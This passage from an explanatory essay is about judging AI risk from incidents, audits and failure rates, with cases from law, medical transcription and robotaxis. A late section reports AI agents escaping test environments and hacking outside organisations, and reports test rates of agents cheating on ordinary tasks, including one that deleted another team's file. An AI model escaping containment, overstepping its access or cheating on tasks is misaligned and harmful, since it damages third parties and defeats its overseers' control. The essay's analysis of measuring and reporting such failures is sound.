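An organisation can also check a random sample of its finished documents against their sources. If an auditor checks n documents and finds no errors, the organisation can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3/n of its documents contain errors. A clean sample of 300 therefore rules out error rates above about 1%, but a 1% rate would still mean 500 faulty documents a year for this firm. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, the auditor would have to check about 30,000 documents and find no errors.

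The reviewers Butler Snow hired found no invented citations in 330 other filings. If those filings had been a random sample from a much larger number, the result would have shown only that no more than about 0.9% of all the filings contained invented citations. Sampling works well for measuring common errors, such as misdescribed cases or omissions from medical notes, but it is nearly useless for proving that a rare error won't happen.

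A firm can learn more from a small audit by planting errors. If it adds 50 false quotations to drafts and reviewers find 40, it knows that they miss roughly one in five. It could not learn this rate by waiting for real errors. The firm must remove the other ten before the drafts go out.

Pilots have the same limit as samples. If p is 1 in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 documents has a 9.5% chance of producing at least one failure, so about nine firms in ten would see a perfect trial and then average five failures in the first full year. Releasing a tool in stages is still sensible, because it exposes fewer clients to errors that are common enough to show up early. It also lets the organisation withdraw part of the service instead of all of it. In November 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every city after two traffic incidents and action by California regulators, according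 to *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* (Weaver, 2026). Apple was likewise able to suspend its summaries of news and keep the rest.

*The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) uses a mathematical model of doctors adopting AI to show that a failed pilot can make later attempts permanently easier if enough of the clinic reorganised its work during the pilot. The benefit can disappear if doctors quickly lose trust in the organisation. The paper has no data on real clinics, so failed pilots need to be studied before clinics can expect much benefit from them.

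### Who answers for an error

Naming a person responsible for a document does not establish that anyone opened its sources. A lawyer signs every brief filed in court, and lawyers have signed hundreds with invented citations. Recording who compared each quotation with its source would be more useful, because a reviewer could no longer assume that a colleague had done it.

Responsibility also affects whether professionals use AI at all. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Chen and colleagues interviewed 16 people in the United States (six in medicine, four each in journalism and the public sector, and two in law). They identified four influences on whether someone uses a tool: the person's background, their beliefs about the AI, the consequences for them, and the consequences for others, such as patients or employers. One interviewee in medicine mentioned "the reputational risk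 of being wrong". Another, discussing malpractice insurance, objected to taking instructions from an algorithm "unless they're going to take the liability away".

Some vendors promise to compensate law firms for a chatbot's errors, but one of the two legal interviewees said the lawyer remains solely responsible to the client. Even if a vendor covers part of the cost of a failure, the lawyer's name still appears in the news coverage.

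The interviews also suggest that an employer could start with tasks where AI's errors are easy to notice. A public health worker was comfortable asking AI for spreadsheet formulas because a wrong formula doesn't work. Interviewees in all four fields said that people grew more positive as they used the tools, especially with their organisation's support. However, the confidence staff gain on these tasks may carry over to tasks where errors are harder to notice, as it apparently did for the Butler Snow partner who began by asking ChatGPT about diets.

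Sixteen interviews can't show how much each influence matters, and the researchers found some participants through their published writing about AI. One participant said that people are "usually more swayed by personal stories" and experience than by an AI tool's recommendations. But that remark was about how officials make decisions, not how they react to a story about an AI failure.

### How Cruise lost its permit

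A road accident in 2023 stopped a whole service for a long time, which none of the famous errors in law, journalism or medical transcription did. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her and stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath, so it began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

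On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise then took its vehicles off streets nationwide. Cruise said the incident was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. That figure does not measure what a car might do after causing an injury.

Cruise (2024) published an investigation into its dealings with officials by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that it and GM had hired. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. Staff planned to rely on a 45-second video to show the dragging, so they never mentioned it aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly.

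Cruise's executives were so intent on correcting early news reports, which had wrongly blamed their car for the first collision, that they left out the fact regulators most needed. One executive wrote that "we are drowning". The company showed journalists a clip that ended just before its own car hit the woman, and it kept giving an incomplete account after it had the full video.

Quinn Emanuel called the suspension the result of a "self-inflicted wound" by Cruise's leaders. But the legal grounds in the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) include the performance of the cars, which the department judged unsafe for the public, as well as the misrepresentation of safety information. Quinn Emanuel didn't interview the regulators, and the safety of the cars was outside its task.

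The crash and Cruise's handling of it are hard to separate, because Cruise failed to mention the worst evidence about its car, which was that it drove on with a person underneath. That was dangerous regardless of how promptly Cruise reported it. Full disclosure on 3 October might have saved the permit, or it might have led the DMV to suspend it three weeks sooner. But the omission clearly gave regulators a reason to doubt anything else Cruise told them about safety.

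It also led to a criminal case. Cruise gave the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, a copy of the full video on 3 October, but its written report that day omitted the dragging, as did another report ten days after the accident. Quinn Emanuel had found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. But in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced that Cruise had accepted responsibility for filing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 and set up a safety compliance programme, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case.

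Cruise's founder resigned, and the company fired nine executives and laid off a quarter of its staff, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. It later resumed driving in Dallas and Houston with safety drivers on board. In December 2024, GM ended its funding for the taxis (GM, 2024). IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis* reports that GM had spent nearly $10 billion and blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding. The accident and its aftermath stopped the driverless service within weeks, but they were at most one reason the business ended 14 months later.

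Cruise needed a permit to run driverless taxis in California, which explains much of the contrast with the other cases. The DMV could stop all of those taxis with one order. Nobody needs a comparable permit to write a brief with ChatGPT, so a judge who punishes one lawyer can't stop every other lawyer from using it.

### After a failure

Concealing an AI error gives people a second failure to talk about, one that is easier to blame on a person. The lawyers in *Mata* defended their invented cases for weeks. Ehrlich describes a California lawyer who went further in a case decided in March 2026. When her opponent couldn't find the decisions she had cited, which her AI had invented, she accused him of incompetence.

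Admitting an error quickly avoids this second failure but doesn't undo the first. Butler Snow's lawyers owned up quickly, and the judge still removed them from the case. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA that day, and NHTSA (2026) still opened an investigation. According to Semafor, the public learned of the collision five days later from a Waymo blog post.

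Unlike Cruise, Waymo kept its service running, but its openness may not be the reason. By the company's account, its car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit the child, and it did not then drag the child, as the Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian. The two accidents differ too much to show how much disclosure helps a company.

Dismissing someone shows that an organisation takes a failure seriously, and it can count in the organisation's favour with the authorities. Prosecutors listed the departure of the responsible employees among their reasons for settling with Cruise. Dismissal will lower the error rate if that person ignored a check that everyone else performs, but if nobody was opening the sources, the replacement will send out the same errors at the same rate.

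Changing the process is the only one of these responses aimed directly at p, but it can also fail. Waymo recalled its software in 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that NHTSA is now investigating whether the fix worked. Most of the incidents reported to the regulator happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the new software was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. More driving and closer attention could explain why so many reports are recent, but not why a car with working software would pass a stopped bus. If the reports are accurate, the fix was at best incomplete. A law firm or hospital that announces a new check after a scandal could find out sooner whether it works by planting a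 few errors of the same kind and counting how many get through.

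## What AI incidents can tell the public about risk

A law firm can plant errors in its own drafts and count how many get through review. People outside the firm mostly hear about failures that reach the news. One such failure shows that a kind of error can happen and that existing checks can miss it, but not how often either happens.

### How much one failure should change a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows when a single failure matters:

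odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false).

Suppose a lawyer in early 2023 thought there was a 5% chance (odds of 1 to 19) that chatbots ever invent court cases, then read about the New York brief. Suppose also that such a report had a 90% chance of appearing if chatbots do invent cases and a 1% chance if they don't, since a dishonest lawyer might falsely blame a chatbot. The odds become 90 to 19, so the lawyer should now be about 83% sure that chatbots invent cases.

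A lawyer who reads about another invented citation in 2026 already knows that they happen and wants to know how often. Suppose the lawyer thinks the share of AI-drafted briefs with an invented citation is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. If lawyers have filed a million AI-drafted briefs, at least one almost certainly contained an invented citation at either rate, so the news shouldn't change the lawyer's estimate.

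| Belief | Evidence | Chance of the evidence if true | Chance if false | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots sometimes invent cases | A news report of one invented case | 90% | 1% | 5% | 83% |
| The rate is 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000 | At least one faulty brief among a million | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 50% | 50% |
| The rate is 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000 | At least one faulty brief among the first 100 | 63% | 1% | 50% | 98% |
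| The rate is 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000 | A fault in one brief picked at random | 1% | 0.01% | 50% | 99% |

A failure is strong evidence of a high failure rate if the system has hardly been used, or if someone picked the example without knowing it was a failure. A lawyer who finds an invented case in a randomly chosen AI draft learns far more about the failure rate than one who reads about a scandal.

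A failure can also be expected in one respect and surprising in another. By April 2026, readers could learn almost nothing new about chatbots from Sullivan & Cromwell's false citations. But the incident did give them good reason to doubt that compulsory training and a citation check would stop such errors.

### When nothing has gone wrong

The audit figures for law firms use the statistical rule of three. If a system fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If an audit finds no failures in n trials, any failure rate up to about 3/n remains plausible at 95% confidence.

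The scribe company Nabla reported no invented text in the 187 segments on which Whisper had failed. Even if those segments had been chosen at random, a rate of invented text of up to 1.6% would have remained plausible, slightly above the 1.4% that Koenecke and colleagues measured for Whisper.

Measuring the rate of rare, serious failures takes much longer records. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show that self-driving systems differ in severe crashes. In the United States, roughly 1.2 people die on the roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that.

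The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure. A doctor who has signed 1,000 AI-drafted notes without spotting an invented sentence can't conclude that the rate is below 0.3%, because the doctor may have missed some.

### Which failures come to light

The number of failures the public knows about is roughly the number of uses, times the failure rate, times the chance that someone notices and records a failure. Detection bias is the distortion that results when the chance of being noticed and recorded differs greatly between kinds of failure.

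Court filings are usually public, and opposing lawyers and judges check them. People may complain when an article quotes them saying things they never said, as Scott Shambaugh did to Ars Technica, but they have to see it first. Several of the people whom Peter Vandermeersch misquoted denied the quotes only when another newspaper contacted them. Medical notes are private, so errors in them are the least likely to become known.

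The long list of fabricated court citations doesn't establish that AI is less reliable in law than elsewhere, because people may catch and record a larger share of the faults in law. Suppose, using invented numbers, that lawyers and doctors each produce a million documents with AI. One legal document in 1,000 is faulty, and people catch and record a fifth of the faults, or 200. Five medical notes in 1,000 are faulty, but people catch and record only one fault in 1,000, or five. The public would hear of 40 times as many failures in law as in medicine, although medicine actually had five times as many as law.

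In *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, Haber argues that undetected errors can become harder to recognise as professionals copy them from one document to the next. One of his examples is a White House health report of May 2025 that cited made-up sources. Officials at first called these citations "formatting issues". Another is a scientific article with 18 references that nobody could verify, which the journal *PLOS ONE* retracted. The mechanism is plausible, but examples like these can't show how common it is, because people caught both errors.

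### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database is a crowdsourced collection of AI failures of every kind. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them, according to Abraham and colleagues. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor based on news articles.

The monitor's entry on the Ars Technica case, OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published*, gives a summary and lists the industry, the people affected and the types of harm (reputational and economic). AI wrote the summary and the explanation of why the event counts as an incident. The explanation links the false quotations to both ChatGPT and a tool based on Claude Code, although the reporter said the Claude Code tool had refused the task. The entry doesn't include how many quotations journalists have handled with AI, so readers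 can't calculate an error rate from it.

Incident counts that don't account for how widely products are used make popular products look dangerous. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links more of them to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. This may be because OpenAI's products are less reliable, or because more people use them and more reporters write about them. According to the study, databases built on media coverage miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large companies from the English-speaking world.

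Trends in reported incidents are also hard to interpret, because the count could rise or fall while the failure rate stays the same. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that public interest in AI leads to more reports, while growing familiarity may lead journalists to ignore incidents they would once have covered.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these influences in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. In one test case, they asked how often chatbots encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when Americans talk to them about suicide or self-harm.

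| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates and general reports | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful responses as a share of these conversations | 60% | 33% |

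Entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, and those in the OECD monitor rose almost tenfold. The researchers estimate that harmful conversations rose by a factor of only 1.7 and that the share of conversations that went wrong fell by almost half. Each conversation had probably become safer even though the total harm had grown, but a reader of the databases might conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous.

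The estimates are rough. They extend OpenAI's own figures to every chatbot. The figures for harmful responses also came from conversations that OpenAI described as challenging, so the true shares may well be lower in both years. Mengesha and colleagues estimate a probability of about 59% that use rose while harm per conversation fell. They decline to answer some questions. For example, they don't estimate whether cyberattacks using AI are becoming more harmful, because attackers don't report their failures.

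Better denominators would have to come largely from the organisations that use AI. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends working with them to obtain audit data and records of near misses (failures caught in time). Aviation already has a confidential system for reporting near misses. The European Union's AI Act makes some companies report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the authorities do not have to combine the reports or share them with the public.

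### Accidents as signals

It can be reasonable to pay close attention to a single accident even without knowing how often such accidents happen. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Science* in 1987 that a small accident in an unfamiliar technology can have enormous consequences if people take it as a signal of worse to come. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm, because people understand trains and already know they sometimes crash. Slovic's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody at the time but led to stricter regulation and public opposition to nuclear power.

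Bayes' rule supports Slovic's reasoning, because evidence should change beliefs most when people know little about a risk. The Cruise accident injured one pedestrian, but it revealed that a driverless taxi could drag someone trapped underneath it, which millions of miles of earlier driving had not shown.

The objection is that vivid incidents then get the attention, whether or not they do the most harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that incident collections favour sudden, alarming events that end up in court. A child may slowly become dependent on a chatbot without any single event that someone could report.

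Slovic's argument is strongest for the first few failures of a new kind. It is a much weaker reason to give the thousandth invented citation as much coverage as the first, because by then the public already knows about the risk. It also doesn't help with slow harms, which someone has to look for by measuring them regularly.

### Falling acceptance in Switzerland

If news of failures makes the public warier of AI, surveys might show it. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and 1,488 in July and August 2023. Respondents rated how acceptable it would be for AI to make seven kinds of decision, such as granting a loan, diagnosing a patient or releasing a prisoner.

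On average across the seven decisions, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. The share who wanted only humans to make the decision rose from 18% to 26%. Average acceptance fell significantly for most of them.

Baumann and colleagues think that stories about hallucinations, bias and other failures probably contributed, but acknowledge that their study doesn't identify the causes. They didn't ask which stories people had read, and they had no comparison group unaffected by the arrival of ChatGPT. All kinds of AI coverage had grown enormously. By the second survey, 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT themselves, so they could have been reacting to their own experience. Respondents could also have been reacting to fears about jobs or about machines with too much power.

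The survey's questions were about AI systems used in decisions on loans and prisoners, not chatbots. Failures by ChatGPT may have reduced acceptance of these other systems, which would fit the experiments on algorithmic transference, but general unease about AI would produce the same result. The fall in acceptance may also be a poor guide to attitudes in the professions, because acceptance stayed fairly stable among people with university degrees, which most lawyers and doctors have.

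### Escapes from test environments

A few incidents can quickly attract official attention. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations. By August, members of the US Congress were demanding urgent action, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

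In October, the European Commission, the EU's executive, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the first test of how the EU would enforce its AI rules. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act, which exempts research, covers accidents during testing.

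The link between the incidents and the inquiry is unusually clear, because the Commission asked about the breaches themselves. The breaches also fit Slovic's idea of a signal, because one escape should have changed the mind of anyone who had assumed that these test environments were secure. But we can't turn the count of four hacked organisations into a rate without knowing the number of tests in which an agent could have escaped.

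In the same week as Bloomberg's report, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which does publish rates. It gives, for 20 models, the share of test runs in which an AI agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

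These rates come from tests, so a customer's agent may cheat more or less often. They are still easier to interpret than the figures in Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, which collects 3,607 unverified user complaints about misbehaving agents. It rates 3.4% of the complaints as severe, but we can't work out from this how often agents fail severely, because nobody knows how many tasks went well.

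No regulator is known to have opened an inquiry because of Gray Swan's figures. This is only weak evidence that incidents have more influence than rates, because the tracker was only days old, while officials had known about the escapes for months. The escapes also harmed outside organisations, whereas the cheating happened in tests that Gray Swan had set up. A ranking may affect customers more than regulators, because customers can switch to a model that cheats less.

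### A fuller way to report a failure

Mengesha and colleagues suggest putting questions about AI harm in a fixed form: how many harmful events happen in a given period among a given group exposed to a risk? Journalists could adapt this by reporting a case together with the failure rate, the denominator and how people found the failures.

| | Invented text in Whisper transcripts | Invented citations in American courts | Cheating by AI agents |
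|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Whisper added a killing to a story about an umbrella | A New York brief cited six decisions that don't exist | An agent told to free up storage deleted a file another team was using |
| Rate | 1.4% | Unknown | 0.8% to 62.8%, depending on the model |
| Denominator | 13,140 segments of recorded interviews, many with people with aphasia | Filings written with AI, which nobody has counted | Test runs in 25 scenarios |
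| How people found the failures | Researchers compared two transcripts of each segment and checked suspicious differences by hand | Mostly opposing lawyers and judges | Gray Swan examined runs of its own tests |

Writing "unknown" is better than leaving the row out, because it stops readers from treating a long list of cases as a high rate. The last row lists the failures that the figure probably misses. In the Whisper study, for example, these were pieces of invented text that appeared in both transcripts.

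The umbrella story is far more alarming than most of the invented text in Whisper's transcripts. A more typical example, such as an invented "thank you", would mislead readers less, though it might also be easier to forget.

Mengesha and colleagues gave a questionnaire to people working on AI risk, and 90% of the 44 who answered said the aims of the researchers' method were needed. But the questionnaire didn't test whether the public would understand or remember the method's result. Graeber and colleagues found that people remembered information somewhat better after imagining a typical example behind it. This is encouraging, but a striking case might still make people forget the number beside it.

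Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read only the case, only the rate, or all four items, with either a typical case or a shocking one. A day later and again a month later, they could ask participants to estimate the failure rate, then give them an AI draft with planted errors to see how carefully they check it. The fuller report would be worth adopting if its readers gave more accurate estimates and caught more of the errors than people who read only the case.
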